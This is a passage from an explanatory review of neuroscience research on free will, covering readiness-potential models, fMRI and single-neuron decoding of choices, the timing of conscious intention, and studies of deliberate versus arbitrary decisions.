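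### What would tell the models apart

The models look alike after averaging but differ in what they predict for individual trials.

| Account | Activity before a single movement | Activity when no movement follows | What determines the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical preparation | Little change, then a rise at a fairly regular interval before the movement | No such rise, unless the person cancels a movement | An unconscious decision when the rise begins |
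| Stochastic accumulator | Irregular ups and downs, the last of which reaches the threshold | Similar rises that fall short | Fluctuations up to the last moment |
| Steady linear rise | A straight climb throughout the trial | A climb that has not yet reached the threshold | The starting level and rate of climb |
| Slow waves | A negative phase of a continuing wave | The same waves | Partly the phase of the wave |

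Scalp EEG is poorly suited to checking this, because background noise hides the RP in single trials. One group used the averaged RP as a template and searched continuous recordings for matches. Schurger and colleagues object in their review that in such noisy recordings any template will produce matches, which may be unrelated to the activity that produces the RP. Electrodes inside the brain would give a clearer signal, but researchers would also need recordings from periods when nobody moves (see "Can a choice be read from the brain before the person knows it?"). If the rise is steady, the slope of the signal early in a trial should predict when the person will move. If the accumulator model is right, early activity should predict the timing poorly, and predictions should improve as the movement approaches.

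Gavenas and colleagues tried to distinguish the models with EEG by interrupting people and asking whether they had been preparing to move. Excluding trials in which people could no longer stop, the RP-like build-up before the interruption was about the same whether they answered yes or no. In simulations, the classical model and the steady rise both predicted a clear difference. The 2012 accumulator did not, if people based their answers on whether the signal rose or fell just after the interruption (see "When do people become aware of intending to act?"). Under the same assumption, the 2018 version with pink noise did not match the data. This is the most direct evidence so far for random accumulation over a steady rise, but it depends on how people arrive at their answers. When Gavenas and colleagues assumed that the answers were unrelated to the RP, every model they tested matched the data.

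### What follows if the accumulator is right

If the accumulator model is right, the onset of the RP is not a decision to move, so the interval of about 350 ms between that onset and W time is not a delay between a decision in the brain and the person's awareness of it. Schurger and colleagues use "decision" only for the moment when x crosses the threshold, about 150 ms before the button press. Their participants reported the urge to move 152 ms before the press, so people may be roughly right about when the decision happens.

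Replying to an earlier threshold proposal, Libet argued that something would still have to push the activity upwards from the start of the RP. In the accumulator model, no new input begins at that point. The constant input has been present since the trial began, and noise can raise or lower the activity at any time.

The onset of the RP isn't a decision in the steady-rise model either. But that model leaves less room for conscious causation than Libet's account, because the starting level and rate of rise fix the moment of movement several seconds before the person reports an urge. So showing that the onset isn't a decision doesn't by itself show that the decision comes late.

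The accumulator model places the decision late, which removes one argument against conscious causation, but it provides no evidence that consciousness makes the decision. The equation has no term for consciousness, and Schurger and colleagues distinguish the threshold crossing from the conscious urge, which they say may or may not have a causal role. The urge could help to cause the crossing, result from it or accompany it. People's ability to report the time of the decision accurately doesn't help to choose between these possibilities, since people can also accurately time events they didn't cause, such as the firing of a starting pistol.

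The accumulator may trouble some philosophers for a different reason. If noise determines when I move, it is unclear in what sense I determine it. According to the 2021 review, this is likely to bother those who believe that a free action must originate in an agent whom nothing else causes to act. Schurger and colleagues' 2012 paper gives an everyday example that makes this less worrying. Someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee in reach will eventually take a sip. She wants the coffee and put it there to drink it, but she has no reason to reach for it at one moment rather than half a second later. She is still the author of the action if such details are left to chance, since the intention and the movement are hers. Noise would threaten her responsiveness to reasons only if it also determined her choice when she had good reasons to choose one way. An experiment with charitable donations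 helps to test this (see "Do these findings apply to choices made for reasons?").

The noise doesn't show that more than one outcome was possible either. In the model, "random" means only that the equation doesn't predict the fluctuations. In the brain, they might have no sufficient cause, or they might result from many small causes that nobody can track. Schurger's simulations fitted the waiting times and the RP even though every simulated movement was fully determined, because the computer generated the pseudo-random numbers by a fixed rule.

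## Can a choice be read from the brain before the person knows it?

Libet's participants chose only when to move, and the readiness potential (RP) is of little use for predicting which of two actions a person will choose. Since 2008, researchers have tried to predict that choice from brain activity by *decoding*, which means training a statistical classifier to identify what a person is doing or will do. They report lead times of up to several seconds, too long to be explained by small errors in reporting when one decided.

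### Left or right, add or subtract

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues scanned 14 people with fMRI and analysed the data from 12. The participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half-second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter was on the screen when they decided. In about nine trials out of ten, they reported deciding within a second before the press.

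The researchers searched the brain one small sphere of tissue at a time. For each sphere, they trained a classifier on nine of a participant's ten runs to distinguish the activity that went with left presses from the activity that went with right presses, and then tested it on the tenth run. In two regions the classifier beat chance seven seconds before the reported decision. One was the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. The other was on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, around an area called the precuneus. Because the fMRI signal lags behind neural activity, Soon and colleagues estimated that the neurons were ahead of the decision by up to ten seconds. The accuracy was about 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. (A later review, *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, puts it at 55 to 60 per cent.)

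People may have consciously picked a hand early and then waited to press. Soon and colleagues reply that the motor cortex would then have started preparing that hand early, but they found no information about the choice there until around the time of the press.

A second experiment, from 2013, tested a choice between mental tasks rather than hand movements. *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017), a doctoral dissertation that reprints both studies, describes how participants decided whether to add or subtract the next two numbers to appear on a screen. They then picked their answer from four options in random positions, so they couldn't prepare a finger movement when they decided. In the 17 people whose data the researchers analysed, the classifier predicted the choice four seconds ahead, with 59.5 per cent accuracy in the middle part of the frontopolar cortex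 and 59.0 per cent around the precuneus. Allowing for the fMRI lag, the lead was about seven seconds.

These percentages measure how well the classifier sorted combined trials, not single choices. For each run, the researchers combined the brain activity for all the left presses into one pattern and for all the right presses into another. Ten runs gave 20 patterns per person at each time point, so 60 per cent means getting 12 right, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Combining trials reduces noise, so the accuracy for a single decision would probably have been lower. The researchers also took the figures from the places in the brain where decoding worked best, which tends to inflate them.

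Critics have suggested that the classifier was picking up traces of the previous choice. People are bad at choosing randomly, and Soon reports that one could guess the next choice from the last one with 62 to 64 per cent accuracy, without a brain scanner. But if that were the only source of the result, the classifier would have had to read the previous choice from the brain almost perfectly. The researchers answered the objection well by relabelling each trial with the choice before it, and the same regions then gave no significant result. Still, someone's last button press predicts the next one about as well as the scanner does, so a signal can predict a choice this accurately without being a decision.

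### A decision or a leaning?

We can express the value of a prediction in bits. Settling a choice between two equally likely options takes one bit. If a prediction is right with probability p, and equally often for both options, it supplies

information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The information in the signal is zero at p = 0.5 and one bit at p = 1. At p = 0.6 it is 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03 of a bit, which is about 3 per cent of the information needed to know the choice. Someone who used the signal to bet on 100 choices would win about 60 times, instead of about 50 by guessing.

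Such a weak signal has two possible explanations. The brain may already have decided, and fMRI may show the decision only imprecisely. Or the brain may be leaning slightly towards one option, and the person could still choose the other. The low accuracy doesn't settle this, because fMRI is imprecise even when the decision is certainly over. According to Soon, accuracy in the primary motor cortex stayed below 80 per cent after people had pressed the button. But 80 per cent accuracy corresponds to 0.28 bits of information, about ten times as much as the early signal provides.

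Soon's dissertation describes a repeat of the button experiment with a stronger scanner. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex became more consistent as the decision approached. Either a growing leaning or an early decision that becomes easier to detect would produce this result. In a 2008 press release carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, the researchers said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse what these regions have prepared.

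A leaning is what one would expect in these experiments. The participants had no reason to prefer left to right, so something had to break the tie, and whatever the brain happened to be doing a few seconds earlier could have helped to break it. (For choices with something at stake, see "Do these findings apply to choices made for reasons?")

The two explanations have different consequences for conscious causation. If the brain has already made the choice seven seconds ahead, the later conscious decision can have little effect. If the early activity only biases the choice, the conscious decision may still determine the outcome. In both cases the person is the author of the choice, since the signal comes from their own brain. An accuracy of 60 per cent does not show whether the person had open alternatives, because we would see it if the choice were still open, but also if it were fully determined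 and we measured its causes badly.

### Recording from single neurons

Electrodes inside the brain record activity with much less blur than sensors outside it. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 patients who moved a finger whenever they liked and reported when they had first felt the urge. More and more neurons changed their firing over roughly the last 1.5 seconds before the reported time. Of the 760 cells in the medial frontal lobe, which includes the SMA and pre-SMA, 55 fired faster than at baseline, 73 fired more slowly, and the remaining 83 per cent showed neither change. The proportion that changed was highest in the SMA, at 37 of 163 cells.

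The paper's highlights, reprinted by MindBlog (2011), report that predictions from single trials were 90 per cent accurate. By the formula above, that is 0.53 of a bit, far more than fMRI provided. But these predictions were about whether a decision to move was coming, whereas the fMRI predictions were about which action the person would choose. The review *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* describes some evidence about the choice too. When patients could use either hand, firing increased more in neurons on the side of the brain opposite the hand they went on to use. These neurons are in a region where electrical stimulation can produce an urge to move (see "How often is the sense of agency wrong?"), so they plausibly contribute to the decision. Whether their early activity commits a person to moving is harder to say, because that depends on how often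 the same activity occurs when no movement follows.

### Why a reliable antecedent can predict poorly

Suppose that a researcher cuts a long recording into 1,000 stretches of two seconds. A movement follows 100 of them, and 90 of those 100 contain a ramp, meaning a slow rise in activity. The researcher then checks the other 900 stretches and finds ramps in half of them. (I have made these numbers up to show the arithmetic.)

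| | Ramp | No ramp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement follows | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No movement follows | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

A ramp comes before 90 per cent of the movements, so it will show up clearly in any average of the recordings before movement. But a movement follows only 90 of the 540 ramps, or 17 per cent, so someone who predicted a movement from each ramp would be wrong five times out of six. Movement-locked averaging can't reveal this because it uses only the top row of the table.

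*The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* (Jeay-Bizot et al., 2026) gives the example of weight gain, which on average precedes a diet but is a poor predictor of when someone will start one.

Classifiers don't automatically solve the problem, because they need examples of "no movement" to learn from. Many researchers, including Fried and colleagues, took these from an earlier part of the same trial. Because brain activity drifts slowly, a classifier can tell the last second before a movement from a moment two seconds earlier, even if the drift has nothing to do with moving. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated "movement" and "no movement" trials generated in exactly the same way. A classifier comparing the two sets performed at chance, but one comparing late with early moments in the same trials grew more accurate well before the supposed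 movement.

This weakens claims to predict *when* someone will act. Soon and colleagues reported that they could predict the timing of a decision from activity in the SMA and pre-SMA as early as five seconds ahead, but they trained their classifier to distinguish only between time points before a decision. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues raise a related objection to *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, which took its comparison data from random moments in the same trials. The objection doesn't apply to the left-or-right result, which came from comparing left trials with right trials at the same time relative to the decision.

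### Classifying signals that contain no forecast

A different problem does affect the left-or-right result. Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, simulated a man who moves along a narrow room one random step left or right at a time. Each end wall has a light and a button, and he presses the button whenever he reaches the wall. The light flashes only if the power is on, which happens rarely and at random moments unrelated to his position. The steps before a flash on the left count as a "left" trial, and those before one on the right count as a "right" trial.

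Nobody watching the man can predict which light will flash next. Even if he is standing beside the left wall, he will probably cross the room many times before the power comes on. But when Rusconi and Valleriani aligned the trials at the flash and trained the same type of classifier that Soon and colleagues used, its accuracy was above 50 per cent several steps before the flash and reached 100 per cent at the flash.

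The classifier succeeds because lining up the trials by the flash gives it information that nobody has at the time. If a light is going to flash in three steps, a man near the left wall will probably set off the left one. But the researchers know the flash is three steps away only because they worked backwards from it. The effect also depends on the man's position changing slowly. In a second version he could jump to any position at every step, so his position was unrelated to the one before, and accuracy stayed at 50 per cent throughout.

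Accuracy above chance before a choice therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone could have forecast the choice. The early activity can still affect the outcome. The man's position affects which light flashes if the power comes on soon, and a leaning similarly becomes a choice only if the moment to act arrives before the leaning changes.

The model also does not fully match the fMRI results. In the simulation, accuracy rises until the flash, but Soon and colleagues report that the information in the outer part of the frontopolar cortex tended to be highest at the earliest time they tested. A process like the man's wandering would not produce this early peak by itself.

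### Comparing movement with waiting

To fill in the bottom row of the table, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues recorded people who were waiting for the same event but were not going to move. Their 15 participants wore EEG caps and watched a slideshow of nature photographs, for between 350 and 1,400 trials each. Before each photograph, the word "manual" or "automatic" appeared. On manual trials, participants looked at the picture for at least about three seconds, then pressed a button to move on whenever they wanted. On automatic trials, the computer changed the slide after a delay drawn from that participant's manual viewing times, so people waited about equally long for a new picture in both conditions.

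The averaged recordings before button presses showed the familiar slow build-up, starting between 0.5 and 1.1 seconds before the press, depending on how the researchers measured it. Some build-up also preceded the automatic changes. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell manual from automatic trials, using half a second of EEG at a time. They scored it by how often it would rank a randomly chosen manual trial as more movement-like than a randomly chosen automatic one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score stayed near 0.5 until about 100 ms before the press and rose to 0.87 just after it. When they instead used the older method of comparing each window with an earlier one from the same trials, the classifier appeared to succeed one to two seconds sooner.

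Three more people did a version closer to Libet's, without pictures. On manual trials they waited for an urge and acted on it, and on automatic trials they watched for urges but didn't act. The results were much the same.

Jeay-Bizot and colleagues conclude that the slow build-up in the EEG doesn't show a commitment to move, and that the brain commits to moving late. *eLife* published the paper with two reviews that raise several objections. The most serious is that the conclusion rests on failing to find a difference in a sample of 15. The score rises slightly above 0.5 earlier than 100 ms before the press, though not significantly, and the averaged EEG looks different in the two conditions from about 500 ms before. A classifier that detects the large signals around a movement could still miss a small early one. One reviewer adds that the researchers' EEG processing may have left in avoidable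 noise. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues themselves mention that they could classify some participants' trials much earlier than other participants'.

The reviewers also point out that the score at 100 ms before the press uses a half-second window, from 600 to 100 ms before it, so earlier activity may have contributed. However, the classifier did poorly with a window ending 200 ms before the press, which contains most of the same data, so the earlier activity was not enough without the last 100 ms or so of the later window.

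Another objection is that the two conditions differ in whether the person moves as well as in whether they intend to. The late rise in the score may therefore reflect the movement itself and tell us little about intention. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues reply that an additional difference should have made the trials easier to tell apart. That is a fair defence of the early null result, but it doesn't show what the classifier detected at the end.

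The experiment makes it hard to treat the slow build-up as a sign that the brain has decided. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule out an early commitment that EEG doesn't pick up, and they suggest that one might exist at the level of single neurons. Testing this would require repeating Fried's recordings with a waiting condition of this kind.

### The point of no return

Researchers can also test for commitment directly by asking people to stop. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had people play against a computer that tried to predict their movements from their EEG. Uithol and Schurger (2016), in *Reckoning the Moment of Reckoning in Spontaneous Voluntary Movement*, explain that the computer looked for the readiness potential (RP) as it developed and showed a stop signal when a movement seemed likely. People could still cancel the movement if the signal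 came at least about 200 ms before it would have started. After this *point of no return*, they could not prevent the movement from starting.

A person can still refrain from moving after an RP has become strong enough for a computer to act on it. This counts against Libet's assumption that the start of the RP marks a decision, at least if decisions are final. It is also the clearest evidence so far about responsiveness to reasons, because the stop signal gave people a reason not to move, and they acted on it until the last fifth of a second before movement.

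The result is less helpful to Libet's idea of a conscious veto, which requires that people can still cancel a movement after they notice the urge to make it. If people can no longer cancel in the last 200 ms before they move, and they notice the urge only 120 to 150 ms before, they notice it too late to stop. But the 200 ms include the time it takes to see the signal and react to it, which a person who changes her own mind would not need. The reported time of the urge may also be wrong (see "When do people become aware of intending to act?").

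### Is cancelling prepared unconsciously?

The veto would give consciousness a special role only if it differed from the decision to move. *New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”* (2016), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, argues that it does not, because deciding not to do something is also a decision. It could have the same kind of causes in the brain, and a scanner might predict it just as well. Rusconi and Valleriani also reject the idea of a conscious mind that intervenes from outside, and hold that particular brain networks carry out the veto. Fried's recordings partly fit this view. Among the neurons whose firing changed before a movement, more slowed down than sped up, and some of those that slowed may normally hold movements back.

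The brain carries out the veto, but the veto could still be conscious, since conscious decisions presumably depend on the brain too. However, the brain's role doesn't support Libet's claim that a veto, as a control function, is exempt from his own argument about decisions to move.

Schultze-Kraft's experiment can't show whether such preparation takes place, because his participants stopped in response to a signal on a screen, and the question is about people who change their minds unprompted. Those cases are as difficult to study now as they were for Libet, since without a movement, researchers have nothing to align their recordings to. Researchers who found a build-up of brain activity before spontaneous cancellations would also have to check how often the same build-up occurs when people go ahead and move.

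## When do people become aware of intending to act?

If W times are accurate, people notice the urge to move with little or no time left to cancel the movement. But those times depend on people's memory of what a clock showed when they noticed the urge.

### Reports made after the movement

In the experiment by Libet and colleagues, the students reported each urge only after the movement, when they already knew they had moved. Triggiani and colleagues therefore distinguish the time when an intention begins in the brain, the time when the person becomes conscious of it, and the time the person later reports. Researchers can directly observe only the last.

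Events after a movement can change when people say they decided to make it, which suggests that they do not perceive the moment of deciding directly. In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, Banks and Isham (2009) had participants press a button that made no click. A beep 5 to 60 ms after the press misled them about when they had pressed it, and the later the beep came, the later they said they had decided. At every delay longer than 5 ms, they placed the decision after their muscles had begun the movement. In a second experiment, participants watched their own hand on video and reported deciding 44 ms later when the picture lagged by 120 ms than when it did not lag.

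Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007), in *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disturbs the brain tissue beneath it with a magnetic pulse. According to Triggiani and colleagues, a pulse over the pre-SMA moved the reported time of intention 9 ms earlier if it came at the start of the movement and 16 ms earlier if it came 200 ms afterwards. Pulses over the motor cortex had no such effect, and neither did pulses half a second or more after the movement. A shift of 16 ms is tiny, but a pulse that comes after the movement can't have changed when the person intended to move, only her later estimate of that time.

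The evidence about sounds is less consistent. Triggiani and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which a tone after the movement left W unchanged, provided people knew in advance that they would have to report it. But in *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, Kong, Barlerin and colleagues (2026) found that a tone 250 ms after a key press drew people's reports of both the decision and the press towards it, although their 25 participants also knew what to report. People may also learn how far to count back from a tone. In *Learning to infer the time of our actions and decisions*, Matute, Cubillas and Garaizar (2017) played tones either immediately after a key press or half a second later. With experience, participants gradually adjusted their estimates of when they had pressed the key and when they had decided to press it.

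Watching for an intention may also change the brain activity researchers want to time. Kong and colleagues recorded a larger early readiness potential (RP) when people reported their decision than when they reported the press, at least when no tone followed. Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2006), in *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions*, found that timing an intention increased activity in the pre-SMA, and that people with a larger increase reported earlier intentions.

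People are sometimes wrong about whether they made a decision at all. In an experiment by Kühn and Brass that Triggiani and colleagues review, people prepared to press a button in response to a picture, but in some trials a change of colour told them to decide whether to go ahead. Many of the presses they said they had decided on were as fast as presses made without a decision, so they had probably been unable to stop. *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice* reports a similar error about what people chose. Participants quickly picked one of several options, and then one option was highlighted at random. When the highlight came soon after they thought they had chosen, they said more often than chance would predict that they had picked the highlighted option.

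### How wrong is W?

The shifts in these experiments are much smaller than the 350 ms between RP onset and W in Libet's data. However, they show only how far a beep or a pulse moves people's reports, which may have been inaccurate to begin with. Libet corrected for such inaccuracy using his students' reports of when they felt pulses to the skin, which moved W about 50 ms closer to the movement.

When Tomáš Dominik and colleagues repeated the experiment, their participants reported the pulses 193 ms later than Libet's had, which was about 146 ms too late. Correcting for that error would move their W in the opposite direction, from about 100 ms before the movement to about 245 ms before it. Dominik's team suspected that the difference arose because they had not trained participants to time the pulses. Kong and colleagues' participants also placed tones about 134 ms too late when they only listened.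 These errors were measured with pulses and tones, so it is unclear which correction, if any, should be applied to reports of an urge.

Memory of the movement may also make W too late. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) point out in *Action fluency and conscious intention* that the movement comes after the intention, so people will report the intention too late if their memory of moving pulls their estimate towards it. This would leave more time for a conscious intention to have an effect. Banks and Isham instead concluded that the brain produces the action largely unconsciously and that people work out afterwards when they must have decided. Their data are better evidence that people infer the time of the decision than that the brain produces the action largely unconsciously. A person can be wrong about when she made a conscious decision but right that she made one, just as she can misremember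 when she made a phone call.

### Asking people before they move

The *probe method* avoids the clock by interrupting people at unpredictable moments. In 2008 Matsuhashi and Hallett asked people to move whenever they liked while tones sounded at random times. If they were already preparing to move when they heard a tone, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise they ignored it.

Suppose a person can recognise an intention from 1.4 seconds before a movement, and can cancel the movement until 0.2 seconds before it. Any tone between those two times will stop her from moving. When researchers line up the tones with the movements she made, they will find hardly any tones in that interval, and the start of this gap shows when she could first recognise the intention. Matsuhashi and Hallett's estimate was 1.42 seconds before the movement, about seven times as long before it as Libet's W.

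They explained the difference with two thresholds. As preparation builds up, it first crosses a *latent threshold*, after which people can report an intention if prompted. Later it crosses a higher, *spontaneous threshold*, and people notice the intention without a prompt. On this view, the tones measure when preparation crosses the first threshold, and Libet's clock measures when it crosses the second.

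Whether this undermines Libet's claim depends on whether a person is conscious of an intention that she could report but has not yet noticed. Someone absorbed in a novel may say, when asked, that the fridge is humming. She may have been hearing it faintly all along, or the question may have made her hear it. If people are likewise faintly aware of a latent intention before the tone, they are conscious of their intentions long before the point of no return. If the tone makes them aware of it, then without a tone they would become aware as late as Libet thought.

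The estimate of 1.42 seconds is also accurate only if people can check their intentions instantly and without disturbing the preparation. Gavenas and colleagues point out that if the check takes 300 ms, the estimate is 300 ms too early, because people will also cancel movements that they began to intend just after the tone. When no movement follows a tone, it can also be hard to tell whether the person cancelled one or had not intended one. In a version of the task described in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, people pressed a button to move on from landscape photographs, and whenever they did not press it, the researchers asked whether they had cancelled.

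### Two experiments that disagree

If the slow rise of the readiness potential (RP) reflects preparation that people can report when asked, it should be larger before a probe when they are intending to move. Two teams found this in 2019 and 2020. In the 2019 study, however, people had to move at once if they were already preparing when the probe came. They may have been unable to stop some of these movements, and because the RP is large before any imminent movement, this could explain the difference. When some of the same researchers had people answer with the other hand in 2023, the difference disappeared.

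Gavenas and colleagues designed their experiment to separate such late cases. Their 24 participants waited about three seconds in each trial and then pressed the space bar whenever they liked. If a tone sounded first, they had to hold back, and a second later they said whether they had been preparing to press. The researchers counted a press within 200 ms of the tone as a failure to stop, which happened after 24 per cent of the tones.

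The 20 people who had a visible RP showed about the same voltage before "yes" and "no" answers. The Bayes factor for the last 250 ms before the tone was 0.091, so the data were about 11 times as probable if there was no difference as under the alternative the researchers tested. A clear RP came before the failures to stop, and when the researchers mixed those trials with the "yes" trials, the difference that earlier teams had found came back. People said "yes" more often the longer a trial had lasted, so they were not simply guessing.

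Huang and colleagues used a more meaningful task, in which participants typed as many words as they could from a category, such as animals, in 60 seconds. Tones sounded in some of the pauses between words, and participants answered an on-screen question about whether they had been about to type the next word. If they said yes, they typed the word they had in mind.

The tone interrupted the word, so Huang and colleagues had no movement to measure the time from. They used the lengths of the person's other pauses to estimate when each word would have come. People became more likely than not to report an intention 1.08 seconds before the expected word in the first experiment, which had 23 people, and 1.30 seconds before it in the second, which had 28. Simulations suggested that the method was biased, and correcting for this raised both figures to about 1.8 seconds.

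The second experiment included EEG recordings from 26 people. Over the second before the tone, an RP-like signal was stronger when people said yes than when they said no. The average difference was about half its standard deviation across people (d = 0.53). The test was one-tailed, so it counted only a difference in the predicted direction, but a two-tailed test would still have given a p-value of about 0.01. Huang and colleagues also used the first letter of each reported word to work out which hand would have typed it. Activity had already shifted towards the side of the brain opposite that hand before the tone, but this evidence was weaker (one-tailed p = 0.03).

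| | Gavenas and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pressing the space bar at any time | Typing a word from a category |
| People in the RP analysis | 20 | 26 |
| Average "yes" and "no" trials per person | 20 and 33 | 45 and 46 |
| Baseline for the voltage | 2.5 to 2 seconds before the tone | The last 10 ms before the tone |
| RP-like signal before "yes" | No stronger than before "no" | Stronger than before "no" |

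### Possible reasons for the conflict

Late trials are an obvious possible explanation, because Huang and colleagues did not use a separate stopping rule. They dropped trials in which people typed something other than an answer, often the word they had been about to produce, but these made up only 2.4 per cent of responses. Some people may have been about to hit the first key when the tone came and still managed to answer "yes", but there were probably few such cases, since the tones came on average only 0.6 seconds into pauses that lasted about 2.2 seconds.

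A milder form of this problem is harder to dismiss. On average, the "yes" tones came about 1.1 seconds before the expected word and the "no" tones about 1.4 seconds before. Since the RP grows as a movement approaches, it would be larger before "yes" answers even if it had nothing to do with awareness. A fairer comparison would use "yes" and "no" tones that came equally long before the expected word.

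The baselines differ too. EEG shows changes in voltage, so researchers must choose which stretch of the recording counts as zero. Huang and colleagues used the last 10 ms before the tone, which contain only two or three measurements at the rate they analysed. Random noise in those measurements shifts the curve for the whole trial, but it should affect "yes" and "no" trials equally. Gavenas and colleagues also compared how steeply the voltage changed in the last second before the tone, a measure that does not depend on the baseline, and again found no difference. The choice of baseline is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict by itself.

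Gavenas and colleagues had less than half as many "yes" trials per person, so they could more easily have missed a small difference. Averaging 20 trials leaves about one and a half times as much background noise as averaging 45. Their Bayes factor is evidence against a difference of the size the test assumed, but weaker evidence against a very small one. In their simulations, the model that best matched the data produced a slight difference, which they think EEG is too noisy to detect.

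The tasks may matter most. Unlike someone waiting to press a space bar, someone naming animals first has to search her memory for a word such as "giraffe". When she answers "yes", she may mean that she has found a word, not that she is about to move her fingers. Her brain activity may also reflect the search. The signal was strongest further forward on the head than a typical RP, and it was larger before the tones than before words that people typed without interruption. If the tones simply interrupted ordinary RPs at different stages, averaging should have made the signal smaller. Huang and colleagues suggest that it was larger because the tones were more likely to interrupt long pauses, which have larger RPs.

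The tone came so soon after the previous word that the one second before the tone usually also included the end of that word. Huang and colleagues checked whether activity from the previous word could explain their result and concluded that it could not.

One experiment could test most of these explanations. The same people would press a key at will in some blocks and type words in others, with the same rule about stopping when a tone sounds. They would answer aloud, so that answering did not involve the hand about to move. In a third condition, they would think of words without typing them. Each person would need to hear a few hundred tones, spread over several days. The researchers would then compare tones answered "yes" with tones answered "no" at the same estimated time before movement. If the RP difference also appeared when people only thought of words, it would come from finding the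 word. If it appeared before key presses once there were enough trials, the earlier experiment was too small. If it disappeared once the times were matched, the RP would be related to how soon people move, not to whether they are aware of intending to.

The two results challenge Libet's argument in different ways. If Huang and colleagues are right, people can report an intention during the build-up that Libet considered unconscious, more than a second before they act. That would be early enough for the intention to affect the action, although the shift towards one side of the brain suggests that some preparation still comes first. If Gavenas and colleagues are right, the early RP reflects neither a conscious intention nor a preparation that people can recognise when asked, so its onset cannot show whether awareness comes too late. They suggest people may base their answers on a different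 signal, a rhythm of 12 to 20 cycles per second over the motor cortex that weakens before movement. This rhythm was weaker before "yes" answers, but the Bayes factor for the comparison was 0.71, which is close to no evidence either way.

### Moves that people do not notice

Another approach is to compare actions people are aware of with similar actions they don't notice. Triggiani and colleagues describe an experiment from 1990 in which eight people counted aloud in threes while researchers watched for small, spontaneous hand movements. RPs came before movements that the participants had not noticed making, but these RPs were smaller than those before conscious movements.

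Jin, Agdali and colleagues (2026), in *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action*, made this comparison on a larger scale. Sixty-seven people played a puzzle game, sliding blocks out of the way to free a red one, while trying to remember a video playing in the background. From time to time the board disappeared, and 2 to 8 seconds later the players had to pick out their last move from four options and say how confident they were. The researchers counted a move as noticed if the player's answer was right and in her most confident quarter, and as unnoticed if it was wrong and in her least confident quarter.

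EEG recordings from 57 of the players showed a slow negative voltage that began about 600 ms before they confirmed a move. Its timing resembled that of the late part of the RP, but it was further back on the head, so it may have been a different signal. It was about the same size before noticed and unnoticed moves, but two positive voltages differed. One, between about 900 and 400 ms before the move, was larger for unnoticed moves. The other, in the last 100 ms, was larger for noticed moves, as were responses in the half-second after the move.

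These differences suggest that people's awareness of an action depends partly on what happens in the brain after it, which fits the finding that later events can shift W. They are weaker evidence of when an intention becomes conscious, because Jin and colleagues asked players what they had done, not what they had intended. The moves also began before the moment the researchers counted as zero. When the researchers aligned the recordings with the player's first selection of a block, they found no significant differences.

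The players still made the unnoticed moves themselves, and people normally have a reason for moving a block to clear a path. If the players had no conscious intention when they made these moves, the moves had authorship, and probably responsiveness to reasons, without conscious causation. But the players may have been aware of a move and forgotten it before the quiz. They reported noticing fewer moves after longer delays, although the EEG differences did not depend on the delay. Asking immediately after each move would make forgetting less likely, but the brain's response to the move would be harder to separate from its response to the question.

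## Do these findings apply to choices made for reasons?

Libet and Soon both studied choices for which people had no particular reasons. People usually decide which charity to support or whether to report a colleague based on reasons, and the brain may reach such decisions differently.

### Picking and choosing

A shopper who wants tomato soup has a reason to take a tin, but no reason to take this tin rather than the identical one beside it. In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection "picking" and contrasted it with "choosing", where the person prefers one option. Neuroscientists similarly distinguish *arbitrary* decisions, in which nothing favours either option, from *deliberate* decisions, which people make for reasons and which have consequences.

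Questions of responsibility usually concern deliberate decisions. Verbaarschot, Farquhar and Haselager (2019), in *Free Wally*, point out that a person who is asked why she flexed her wrist at a particular moment can only shrug or say "I just wanted to". That answer gives no grounds for praise or blame. Libet still had a principled reason for studying such movements, since he thought outside factors should not determine a completely free action. On that view, having a good reason to act one way makes the action less free. Anyone who thinks freedom consists in being responsive to reasons will disagree.

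An arbitrary decision can have high stakes. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers may have no reason to favour either, though a life depends on what she does. Whether someone has a reason to choose one option over another is therefore separate from how much is at stake, but experiments often change both at once.

### A thousand dollars for charity

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared deliberate and arbitrary decisions in the same people. They recruited 20 socially active volunteers in California and analysed data from 18. Each volunteer first rated 50 real non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much they wanted to support them with $1,000. They then saw pairs of causes and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In deliberate trials, the key determined which organisation might receive $1,000.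 In arbitrary trials, both might receive $500 each, whichever key the volunteer pressed. A lottery at the end decided which donations the researchers made. Occasional memory questions encouraged volunteers to read the causes in both conditions.

Choices matched the earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time in deliberate trials and 52 per cent in arbitrary ones, where guessing would give 50. When the ratings differed by at least four points, the match in deliberate trials rose to 99 per cent. When they differed by one point, it was 83 per cent, and people took about 0.4 seconds longer. This is good evidence that people responded to reasons, because they went left or right depending on which cause they valued more.

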